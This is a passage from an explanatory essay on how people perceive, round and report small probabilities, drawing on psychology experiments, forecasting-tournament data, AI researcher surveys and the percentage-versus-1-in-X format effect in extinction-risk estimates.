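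Tee and Taylor also assumed that the steps are equal in decision weight. Someone might instead have a few narrow categories for small chances and a few broad ones for everything else. The fitting method would still match that person to the closest equal-step curve, so a best fit at 4 bits is only weak evidence about where the category boundaries are.

A noisy scale, like the one in the bounded log-odds model, could produce much of the same behaviour without any steps. Someone with such a scale will often confuse 3% with 5%, but not always. Suppose an experimenter briefly shows a person two wheels, one with a 3% chance of winning and one with a 5% chance, and asks which is better, 200 times. A person whose scale puts both chances on the same step can only guess and will pick the 5% wheel about 100 times, while a person with a noisy scale might pick it 130 times. With only a few choices per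 pair, the two patterns are hard to tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues found that their bounded log-odds model did better than 11 alternatives, but each alternative was the same model without one or more of its assumptions, so they did not test a stepped scale. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the scale. In its model, a probability p produces an internal signal m = F(p) + noise, and the person works back from m to a best guess of p. The steeper F is, the easier it is to tell nearby probabilities apart despite the noise. The researchers estimated F from dot judgments by 86 people, lottery prices from 75 people and 187,150 choices between gambles by 153 people. In all three tasks F was steepest near 0 and 1, so people represented probabilities there most precisely.

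This effect can be large on a pure log-odds scale, where the steepness of F is proportional to 1/p + 1/(1−p). That expression is 4 at a probability of 50% and about 101 at 1%. Someone who can only just tell 50% from 55% can also only just tell 1% from 1.2%, because the odds differ by the same ratio in both pairs. On Tee and Taylor's illustrative curve, all probabilities between 0.15% and 1.8% are the same, including 1% and 1.2%.

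Both approaches imply that people make finer distinctions near the ends of the scale than in the middle, at least in percentage points. They differ on whether the scale has steps with sharp edges, and neither team's comparison can settle that. Tee and Taylor compared steps with smooth curves, not with this kind of noisy scale. *The Bayesian Origin* assumed that F is smooth and penalised roughness when fitting it, which would have blurred any real steps. Bedi found that an extra boundary at 50% changes the weighting curve, which is also hard to explain with fixed steps because it suggests that precision depends partly on the task.

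No independent group seems to have repeated the wheel experiments. The closest thing to a replication is by the same two researchers, Tee and Taylor (2020), in *A Quantized Representation of Intertemporal Choice in the Brain*. They reanalysed data from an earlier brain-imaging study in which 20 people chose between rewards at different times. To test whether people lump delays together, treating 16 days like 17, for example, they compared smooth and stepped models of how value falls with delay, using two standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. Stepped models fitted best for all 20. That is consistent with their first result, but the sample is small and the steps are in time, so it provides little evidence of how finely people distinguish probabilities.

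### Fifteen times the risk

Most laboratory studies of rare events use probabilities of 5% or more. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, tested probabilities as low as one in 10,000. They gave each of 519 online participants between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth ten cents per thousand, and offered a choice between two options. The riskier one brought larger gains but carried a small chance of losing every point.

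For half the participants, the safer option was a 50% chance of winning five points, with no risk of loss. For the other half, both options could wipe out their points, with a chance of 1 in 10,000 for the safer option and 15 in 10,000 for the riskier one. Perfors and Van Dam set the gains so that, in both groups, the riskier option had the higher expected value for people with fewer than 5,000 points and the lower for people with more.

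Participants slightly preferred the safer option when it had no risk, but a clear majority chose the riskier one when both options had some risk. If they had rounded a chance of about one in a thousand down to zero, both groups should have chosen the riskier option for its larger gains. They seem to have noticed whether there was a risk but paid little attention to its size. The number of points they had to lose made no detectable difference.

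In that experiment, the riskier option had the higher expected value for people with few points, so choosing it was not necessarily a mistake. In a second experiment, with 485 new participants, the chances of loss were ten times higher and the safer option had the higher expected value at every starting level. People still leaned towards the riskier option when both options carried some risk, though by a smaller margin (p = 0.04), and towards the safer option when that option carried no risk.

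Participants also chose a policy for 2,000 plays. Under the first experiment's probabilities, always taking the riskier option gives about a 95% chance of losing everything at least once, compared with about 18% for always taking the safer one. Yet people in the group with two risky options slightly favoured the riskier one. In the second experiment they showed no clear preference, which Perfors and Van Dam took as a sign that people registered the difference to some extent.

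These results show that people failed to act on a fifteenfold difference, but not that they couldn't perceive it. The experimenters had told participants the chances, and most could surely have said which was larger if asked. Perfors and Van Dam compare the result to an effect Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979, in which people ignore whatever two options appear to share and compare the rest. The stakes were also small, because a participant had at most 70 cents' worth of points when making the first choice.

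Fear can also make people treat different probabilities alike. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people may value eliminating two frightening risks almost equally even when one is at least 20 times as likely as the other, because they concentrate on the outcome. An official who responds as strongly to a 0.1% risk of extinction as to a 2% risk may therefore understand that the second is 20 times as likely.

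People can also make finer distinctions when they have something to compare a risk with. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told members of the public how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and tested whether they could judge which plants were safer. Participants needed fairly rich context to do this. The researchers concluded that it helps to show people other risks whose probabilities they have some feeling for, such as death in a car accident. Such comparisons should not help if the limit were a fixed set of internal steps, so at least part of the trouble with small probabilities must come from the lack of a reference point.

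### Where to put a few categories

Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, worked out which set of probability categories is best for making decisions when a person can hold only a few. In one of their examples, a referee has to decide whether a player committed a foul. The referee sees the incident imperfectly and combines that evidence with how often the player commits fouls. Remembering a separate foul rate for every player is too hard, so the referee sorts players into a few types and uses one representative rate for each.

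Let p be a player's true foul rate. If the referee knew p exactly, the lowest achievable expected loss from wrong decisions would be J(p), a curve that is zero when p is 0 or 1 and higher in between. If the referee uses a representative rate a instead, the expected loss follows a straight line that touches J at a and lies above it everywhere else. The vertical gap between the line and the curve is the extra expected loss from using a instead of p.

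The best boundary between two neighbouring categories is where their lines cross, because that is where the representative rate with the lower loss changes from one to the other. In Varshney and Varshney's worked examples, the best representative rate for a category is the average of the rates in it. Because the boundaries and averages depend on each other, the procedure updates them in turn until neither changes.

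When both kinds of mistake are equally bad and all foul rates are equally common, the best three or four representative rates are closer to 50% than evenly spaced ones would be. Players who almost never or almost always foul are easy to judge, so finer distinctions among them change few decisions. Going from one category to two improves decisions by a very large amount, and adding more categories continues to help.

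The best categories move when the mistakes have different costs. Varshney and Varshney also tried making a missed foul four times as costly as a wrongly called one, which pulls the categories towards low foul rates. The reason is easiest to see when the referee has no evidence besides the foul rate. Calling a foul is then worthwhile whenever p is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

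This threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. It falls to 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and to 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad.

Catastrophes resemble the last case. A regulator who thinks missing a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, and who has no further evidence to wait for, would only need to know whether the risk is above or below 0.1%, so two categories would be enough. A scale that divides 0% to 100% into 16 equal intervals would serve that regulator much worse, because its lowest interval runs from 0% to 6.25% and so includes risks on both sides of 0.1%.

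An expert who answers a survey rarely knows who will use the estimate or how much harm that user's mistakes would do. A laboratory deciding whether to delay a release and a government deciding whether to ban a technology may act at very different levels of risk, so categories that suit one may not suit the other. The best categories also depend on how often each probability comes up. Most people rarely have to choose between risks of one in a thousand and one in a million, so treating them as the same may do almost no harm in everyday life, but it could do great harm in a decision about extinction.

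Varshney and Varshney's theory describes ideal categories, but they did not test whether people use them. They took their limit on human capacity from the old rule of thumb that people can keep track of about seven categories, give or take two. Seven categories is roughly 3 bits, and Tee and Taylor's 16 steps are about twice as fine.

### Perceived chances and written numbers

An expert working on paper can distinguish probabilities that would look the same on a coloured wheel. If an engineer finds three serious failures among 4,000 comparable systems, the failure rate is 0.075%, even if that feels no different from 0.2%. Tee and Taylor's illustrative curve would put the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 0.08% in the same category as one in a million, but the experts who wrote numbers like 0.08% did not write one in a million. Forecasting records also suggest that skilled forecasters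 can make useful distinctions finer than a 16-step scale allows.

A difference between two numerical estimates is meaningful only if the expert had some reason to choose one over the other. For AI catastrophe, there is no large set of comparable cases to draw on. A researcher who breaks the problem into parts still has to judge, for example, how likely a company is to deploy a dangerous system and how likely its safeguards are to fail. If 3% and 5% feel the same to her, she may choose between them out of habit, and that choice will affect a final estimate that looks precise.

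Perfors and Van Dam's experiments also show that people don't always use the exact numbers they're given, though this matters less when an expert reports an estimate than when someone acts on one.

Researchers could test AI safety experts by asking about risks that should differ by a known factor. They could first ask for the chance that a particular AI system causes a specified disaster within a year. Some days later, they could ask for the chance that at least one of ten such systems does so, assuming their failures are independent. If the risk from each system is small, the second answer should be almost ten times the first. An expert who gives the same answer both times has treated the two risks as equal. An expert whose answers differ tenfold may have used arithmetic without perceiving any difference, but that is good enough for a published estimate.

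## Rounded answers and the accuracy they cost

An expert who can tell a 3% risk from a 5% risk may still write 5% for both, because most people round probabilities even when they are free to give any number. Good evidence of this comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, found that 49% of one large project's forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. If the forecasters had used all whole percentages equally often, those shares would have been about 11% and 10%. Answers of 0% and 100% alone accounted for 19%.

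Older Americans round too when the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey, asks them for the percent chance of events such as living to a certain age. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari inferred how coarsely each person rounds from their answers to several questions. An answer of 50% could stand for anything from about 25% to 75% if the person only ever answers 0%, 50% or 100%, but probably means something between 47.5% and 52.5% if they use every multiple of five. With Pamela Giustinelli, they later found that about half of respondents round more finely near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so these people might answer 2% or 98% but not 52%.

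A 50% answer may mean "I don't know" rather than a rounded probability. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who write it are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which can have that meaning in everyday English. Someone with no idea whether a certain volcano will erupt this year may write 50% without thinking an eruption is as likely as heads on a coin toss. These answers are more common when people have to supply their own number than with some other ways of asking. Rounding usually moves an answer by a few points, but a "don't know" recorded as 50% could be 49 points too high if the person would have settled on 1% after some thought.

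### A median that stays at 5%

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The newest published results, in Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), come from October 2023, when 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part. (There was another round in 2024, but AI Impacts was still promising its results in October 2025.)

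Every respondent had to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers). The effects ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three randomly assigned questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The first covered AI advances in general, the second only humans failing to control AI, and the third the next 100 years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the medians and means, and Grace and colleagues give the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

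| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median was 10% for extinction from failing to control AI and 5% for extinction from AI advances in general, which looks odd because the first is only one of the ways the second could happen. But different people answered the two questions, and their answers were not very different. When many people answer 5% or 10% and few answer anything in between, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group answers 10% or more. That share was 51% on the first question and 47% on the second, a gap that could easily be chance in samples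 of this size. The 2022 survey had the same pair of medians, and Katja Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, suggested this explanation at the time.

The median can also stay the same while opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. It was also 5% in 2016, although the share answering 50% or more rose from 3% to 9% between 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues, but researchers from those two answered much like everyone else in 2023, so the change in sample probably doesn't explain these declines.

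The 2023 figures show why the median is so stable. About 58% of researchers answered 5% or more and 38% answered 10% or more, so about 20% gave an answer from 5% up to just under 10%. Most of them probably wrote exactly 5%. These answers span roughly the 42nd to 62nd percentiles, so the median is among them. It would stay the same even if everyone who answered 10% or more had answered 5% and everyone who answered less than 5% had answered zero.

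A small difference between groups can change the median. Among researchers with at least ten years in their field, 51.4% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, so their median was 5%. Among those with at least 20 years, 48% did, so their median was below 5%.

Some of the lowest answers probably stand for something else. In 2022, 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 0%, and 27% gave an answer above 0% but below 10%. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that many answers of 0% and 1% might really mean tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. If all the zeros in 2022 had been 0.1%, the mean would have risen by 0.025 percentage points. (Zeros do much more damage to some other methods of pooling answers.)

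Grace doubts that the answers of 5% also stand for tiny probabilities. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and if 5% meant less than 1%, the many answers of 10% and 50% would be hard to interpret. This argument is persuasive for people who round to whole percentages, but someone who thinks only in multiples of five and refuses to write 0% would have to write 5%, however small the probability they believe. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari found that many people round more finely near zero, which makes this less likely to be common among AI researchers, but nobody seems to have checked.

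The means in the table are harder to reconcile. An extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as extinction, because it includes extinction, and its question told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Yet its mean was 9%, against 16.2% for extinction or similar from AI advances. "Fifty-fifty" answers may be part of the reason. A person with no idea can easily write 50% in a single box, but has less reason to put 50% on one of five outcomes. If one respondent in ten had answered 50% on the extinction question and the rest had averaged 9%, the mean would have been 13.1%, more than half of the way from 9% to 16.2%. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could test this by counting the 50s.

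### What a rounded answer costs

Scoring rules put a price on rounding. The *Brier score* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an expert believes the probability is p but reports r. The score the expert should expect is

p(1−r)² + (1−p)r² = p(1−p) + (p−r)²

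Honest reporting would still leave the expert with p(1−p), because the future is uncertain. Rounding adds (p−r)².

Under the logarithmic rule, the expected cost of reporting r is

p ln(p/r) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−r))

This quantity is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is infinite when r is 0 and p is not, because the expert has then given zero probability to something they think might happen.

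| Belief | Answer | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost | Expected harm implied by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 50% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 4% too high |
| 12% | 10% | 0.0004 | 0.0021 | 17% too low |
| 0.2% | 1% | 0.000064 | 0.0048 | five times as high |
| 0.2% | 0% | 0.000004 | infinite | none |

The Brier and logarithmic rules rank rounding errors differently. Rounding 12% to 10% adds about six times as much expected penalty as rounding 0.2% to 1% under the Brier rule, but less than half as much under the logarithmic rule. For someone who believes 0.2%, 0% is a better answer than 1% under the Brier rule but the worst possible answer under the logarithmic rule. In a population of eight billion, a 0.2% chance of extinction means 16 million expected deaths and a 1% chance means 80 million, while rounding 0.2% to 1% adds 0.000064 to the expected Brier penalty.

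Rounding raises the expected Brier score so little because the score treats every part of the scale as equally important for decisions. Suppose a government will pay for a precaution that removes a risk if the probability is above a threshold t, where t is the cost of the precaution divided by the harm. Rounding p to r leads to the wrong decision only if t lies between them, and the loss is then the distance from p to t, multiplied by the harm. If t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, the average loss is (p−r)²/2 times the harm, where (p−r)²/2 is half the increase in the expected Brier score. Under that assumption, t would rarely fall between 0.2% and 1%, but when the harm is extinction, the threshold that matters could well be there. At a threshold of 0.5%, a government that reads 1% instead of 0.2% pays two and a half times what the precaution is worth.

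Rounding also reduces accuracy only slightly when averaged across many ordinary forecasts. If beliefs fall evenly along the scale, rounding to the nearest ten percentage points adds 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, to the average Brier score, and rounding to the nearest five adds about 0.0002. A typical score in the IARPA tournaments was about 0.15, so a study would need very many forecasts to detect either increase.

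### What 888,328 forecasts lost

Friedman and colleagues had enough forecasts to test whether coarser rounding reduces accuracy. They were studying the vague language of foreign policy. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the chance of success was about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Defenders of such phrases say world politics is too complex for anything more exact, and the researchers wanted to know whether numbers contain useful detail that the phrases leave out.

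The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in the IARPA tournaments. The study used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The project randomly assigned some people to work in teams and some to an hour of training in probability. Each year, it named the top 2% of performers superforecasters.

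The researchers sorted the forecasts into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and scored the results. They used two categories to represent verbs such as "we judge", which indicate only that something is more likely than not, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the standard phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". They tried the seven categories with equal widths and with the widths in official guidelines from 2015, which are narrow at the ends (1–5% for "remote") and wider for "unlikely" and "likely".

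The table gives the mean increase in Brier score, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Mean score before rounding | Seven categories, 2015 guidelines | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
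| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Every group lost accuracy under every scheme, and the best forecasters lost most. The very large percentages for superforecasters can be misleading because Friedman and colleagues averaged the percentage changes on individual questions, which lets easy questions dominate. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the 2% to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, raises the score to 0.0051, which is nearly thirteen times as high but an increase of less than 0.005. The medians better represent the effect on a typical question.

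The researchers tested whether confident forecasts about imminent events explained all of the accuracy lost to rounding. They separated out 109,240 forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made in the last two weeks of a question, and divided the rest into three equal groups by time horizon. The results were broadly the same in each group.

The effect of rounding extreme forecasts depended on who made them. For forecasts from 0% to 14%, rounding to the middle of the category worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by a median of 32%. Among all forecasters, scores in that range worsened by a mean of 3.4% but improved by a median of 0.5%. The median improvement was 7.5% under the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Many ordinary forecasters had apparently been too sure that things would not happen, and rounding their low answers to about 7% reduced the penalty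 for this. An analyst could get the same benefit by moving every extreme answer part of the way towards 50%, which would keep a 1% forecast below a 5% one.

The researchers also looked for the smallest number of equal categories that did not cause a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. The average was 6.1 for a question and 11.3 for an individual superforecaster. Skill, training and teamwork were associated with finer distinctions, with an hour of training corresponding to about 0.65 of an extra category. Education and scores on tests of numeracy and reasoning made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for forecasting skill. People who answered more questions also seemed more precise, but that may be because a larger set of forecasts makes small losses easier to detect. For the same reason, 11.3 probably understates how finely superforecasters can judge. That average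 is below the 16 steps on Tee and Taylor's curve, but the standard deviation was 5.6, so some superforecasters probably exceeded 16.

All the volunteers answered in percentages, and the researchers rounded the answers afterwards. The study therefore measures the information lost by rounding, but it can't show how people would have answered if they could choose from only seven phrases.

### Rounding and noise in log-odds

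Categories of equal percentage width group small risks together, so some amateur forecasters on internet forums have rounded in log-odds instead. If each step doubles the odds, the permitted answers near the bottom would be roughly 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%, so even a fairly coarse scale separates 0.1% from 1%. Under this method, a forecaster's precision is the smallest step size at which rounding makes their scores worse.

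Small sets of forecasts are a poor test of how rounding affects accuracy, because rounding can improve a score by luck. If someone gave 75% to an event that happened, and the nearest step is 77%, rounding makes the forecast look better. Very coarse rounding also turns every answer into 50%, which improves the score of anyone who was doing worse than chance.

Adding random noise to the log-odds makes the average logarithmic score fall smoothly as the noise grows, which seems to solve both problems, but the score would fall in the same way for someone who had made the digits up. For example, if the noise either doubles or halves the odds of a 10% forecast, the forecast becomes about 18% or 5%, and the average score falls by 0.022 whether or not the event happens. The two falls are always equal because the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is the log-odds, and noise that averages zero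 leaves the average log-odds unchanged. The size of the fall therefore depends on the forecasts but not on how accurate they were. Rounding in log-odds doesn't have this flaw, but it needs many forecasts with known outcomes, and someone still has to decide how big a loss counts.

### Are the extra digits false precision?

Many people find a guess as precise as 12% slightly ridiculous. Friedman and colleagues quote a textbook on intelligence work in which Mark Lowenthal asks how a six-in-ten chance differs from a seven-in-ten chance, apart from greater conviction. On this view, an expert who writes 12% claims to know more than anyone does, and "about 10%" would be more honest.

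Gregory Lewis replies in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that the rounded number is a worse estimate. If the best guess at the chance of a famine is 12%, rounding it to 10% makes everything calculated from it a sixth too low. The reader also can't tell from the rounded number how unsure the forecaster is, because 10% might be a careful estimate that happens to be round.

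Lewis notes that in research on the same tournament, rounding to the nearest ten percentage points significantly worsened superforecasters' scores but not other people's, while rounding to the nearest five did not significantly worsen even the superforecasters' scores. Lewis thinks it more likely that the other losses were real but too small to detect than that the extra digits contain no information, as one objection holds, because the measured losses grow steadily with coarser rounding and with greater skill. An expected loss of about 0.0002 from rounding to the nearest five would be easy to miss.

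Lewis also argues that an extra digit can be useful even when the forecaster isn't reliable to that level of precision. Someone who can't decide between 10% and 15%, but leans towards 10%, might say 12%. Rounding that to 10% loses the information that they were also considering 15%. Superforecasters, who are more accurate than most forecasters, often give such in-between answers, which suggests that the extra detail isn't only noise.

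Rounding would be harmless if people had only a few probabilities in their heads and chose the last digit at random. Lewis finds that implausible, although it is close to what Tee and Taylor's stepped curve implies. Rounding did improve the median score for ordinary forecasters' most extreme answers, by moving overconfident answers towards the middle, so Lewis goes too far in saying that it shouldn't reliably improve accuracy.

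A more practical objection is that the gain is too small to bother with, and that nobody should trust a decision that changes when 12% becomes 10%. Lewis responds that more research would be worthwhile when a decision is that sensitive. If there is no time for research, the unrounded guess is still slightly better than the rounded one. Lewis accepts that precision is a waste of effort when little depends on the answer, as when someone says they'll be back from town in about a quarter of an hour.

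Lewis suggests that forecasters leave their estimates unrounded and state separately how *resilient* each one is, meaning how much they would expect it to change with more work. A forecaster might say "12%, but with five more hours of work I'd expect to move by six points". An AI researcher could say "0.2%, but a week of study could easily take me to 0.05% or 1%", which tells a reader much more than "about 1%" and makes clear that the figure isn't a measurement.

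### Political forecasts and risks of 0.1%

Friedman and colleagues' results are good evidence that people can make useful distinctions on hard questions without a formula, but much weaker evidence about p(doom). The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and the researchers say their data can't show what happens over several years. The volunteers also practised on questions that had answers, which nobody can do for extinction. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not forecasting. If those experts forecast like the project's ordinary volunteers, their lowest answers may be too low as well as too coarse.

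The study also provides almost no evidence about very small probabilities. The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0% to 14%, so it contains nearly every estimate that separates worried AI safety experts from relaxed ones. For the logarithmic scores, the researchers changed every 0% to 1% to avoid infinite penalties, which removed any difference between those two forecasts.

Even with 380 questions, a tournament designed for small risks could show very little about whether forecasters can tell 0.1% from 0.2%, although the higher probability implies twice as many expected deaths. If all 380 questions were about independent events with a true probability of 0.1%, there would be a 68% chance that none of the events happened. With a true probability of 0.2%, the chance would still be 47%.

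## Asking for a percentage or for one chance in X

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction twice as part of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, first in percentages and then in the 1-in-X format. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction fell by a factor of 600,000.

### The tournament and its public survey

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate change or long-run risks in general. Participants first made private forecasts, then debated online for months and could revise their numbers. The organisers paid cash prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below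 5,000.

Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, the institute's research director, about the results. He said the institute had also surveyed 912 college graduates because it wanted answers from ordinary people. When the graduates answered in percentages, their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first wondered what the institute had learned by asking the specialists.

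The institute then went back to the same respondents with a 1-in-X question. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave an X for each catastrophe.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Human extinction from any cause | Human extinction caused by AI |
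|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, 1-in-X after ten examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Public's first median divided by its second | 750,000 | 600,000 |

In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. Rounding 0.2% up to 1% makes a much smaller difference, multiplying the risk by five.

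### Two changes at once

The second survey changed the units and added the examples at the same time, so its result can't separate their effects. The examples went down to 1 in 10 million. Karger said the institute included them because people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. But such small examples also suggest to respondents that answers of that size are normal.

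The order of the questions may have mattered too. Everyone gave percentages first, and no group answered in percentages a second time. People who are asked the same question again, now with guidance on small probabilities, may take this as a hint that their first answer was too high.

The institute later removed the lowest examples from the list. Several people then chose the lowest number still on it. Karger thought these people might be badly miscalibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 10 million" means roughly "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", and nobody should multiply it by the world's eight billion people to estimate expected deaths.

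Readers who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about whether the 1-in-X format or the examples caused most of the effect. One expected the effect to persist with hardly any examples, because people usually see odds used for rare events such as lottery wins, and percentages for events such as elections. Another suspected that the examples mattered more and proposed a test with two groups. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would use the 1-in-X format but see only fairly common events, the rarest being a 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident.

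A full experiment would add groups with no examples. These are the medians for extinction by AI, with the two known results filled in.

| | No examples | Common events only | Examples down to 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | unknown | unknown |
| 1-in-X | unknown | unknown | 1 in 30 million |

The drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million is about 5.8 orders of magnitude. If people who were asked for one chance in X and saw no examples answered 1 in 1,000, the change of units alone would account for 1.3 of those. The other 4.5 would come from the examples, from any extra effect of combining them with the new units, and from asking the same people twice. Assigning each person at random to a single group would remove the effect of asking twice.

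Such an experiment wouldn't need many experts to detect a large effect. If their answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, about 35 people in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold shift at the 5% significance level. Detecting a twofold shift would take about 390 per group, more AI safety experts than most surveys can reach.

### How people handle ratios

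Psychologists have mostly studied how people read ratios, not how they produce them. In 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported that people see a medical risk of "1 in 200" as larger and more worrying than the same risk written as "5 in 1,000". This became known as the *1-in-X effect*. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues ran five replications a few years later, and three found no statistically significant difference. When they pooled their data with the original experiments, the effect remained but was smaller than Pighin's team had estimated.

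How people read a risk format could also affect the numbers they write in it. If "1 in 1,000" feels like a bigger risk than "0.1%", a person who wants to convey that a risk is tiny will need a larger X. One of the forum critics made this argument about extinction estimates. The laboratory experiments support it only indirectly, because they compared ratios with other ratios, not with percentages. The effect is also far too small to turn 2% into 1 in 30 million by itself.

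People often pay too much attention to the top number of a ratio and too little to the bottom one. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that students rated a disease as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice the first. In a 1-in-X answer, the top number is always 1, so the size of the risk depends on the bottom number, which people tend to neglect. The scale is also reversed, because a larger X means a smaller risk. When David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked women in 1999 which of two risks was greater, 73% answered correctly with rates per 1,000, but only 56% did with 1-in-X ratios.

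Small probabilities can be hard to express as percentages. Lisa Schwartz and colleagues found in 1997 that only about a fifth of a group of American women could convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. Someone who can't make that conversion may put down 1% instead of 0.1% because 1% is the smallest percentage they are comfortable with.

A 1983 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and Don MacGregor is closer to the institute's survey because people had to produce the numbers themselves. Some estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a condition die of it. Others estimated how many people survive the condition for each one who dies, which is close to the 1-in-X format. Converted to the same units, the typical answers were roughly as follows:

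| Condition | Asked for deaths per 100,000 | Asked for survivors per death | Actual deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 390 | 26 | 1 |
| Heart attack | 13,000 | 130 | 16,000 |
| Cancer | 11,000 | 160 | 37,500 |

Asking for survivors per death lowered the estimates by a factor of 15 to 100. The question included no list of rare events to suggest small numbers, so changing the form of the answer can have a very large effect by itself. The lower estimate was closer to the truth for influenza but much further from it for heart attacks and cancer.

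People ranked the conditions in a similar order whichever way Fischhoff and MacGregor asked. The institute's survey showed a similar pattern. The public's median for extinction by AI was 40% of its median for extinction from any cause when people used percentages, and 50% when they used the 1-in-X format. Medians can hide a lot of inconsistency in individual answers, but this ratio changed little even though both medians were several hundred thousand times lower in the 1-in-X format. People may have a fairly stable sense of how one catastrophe compares with another without having a stable sense of how likely either is.

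### Whether experts would move too

The critics on the forum asked whether the experts' 3% was also a product of the percentage format. One asked whether the same experts might have said something like 1 in 50,000 if asked for one chance in X. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters should be more at ease with probabilities. The critic accepted both points but replied that they don't show how much smaller the effect was.

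The critic imagined a format change that lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. Both groups' answers would still change less than the public's did, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the best-known disagreement in the tournament would disappear. Even a much smaller effect could matter. If experts' answers fell by a tenth as many orders of magnitude as the public's did, their 3% would become 0.8%.

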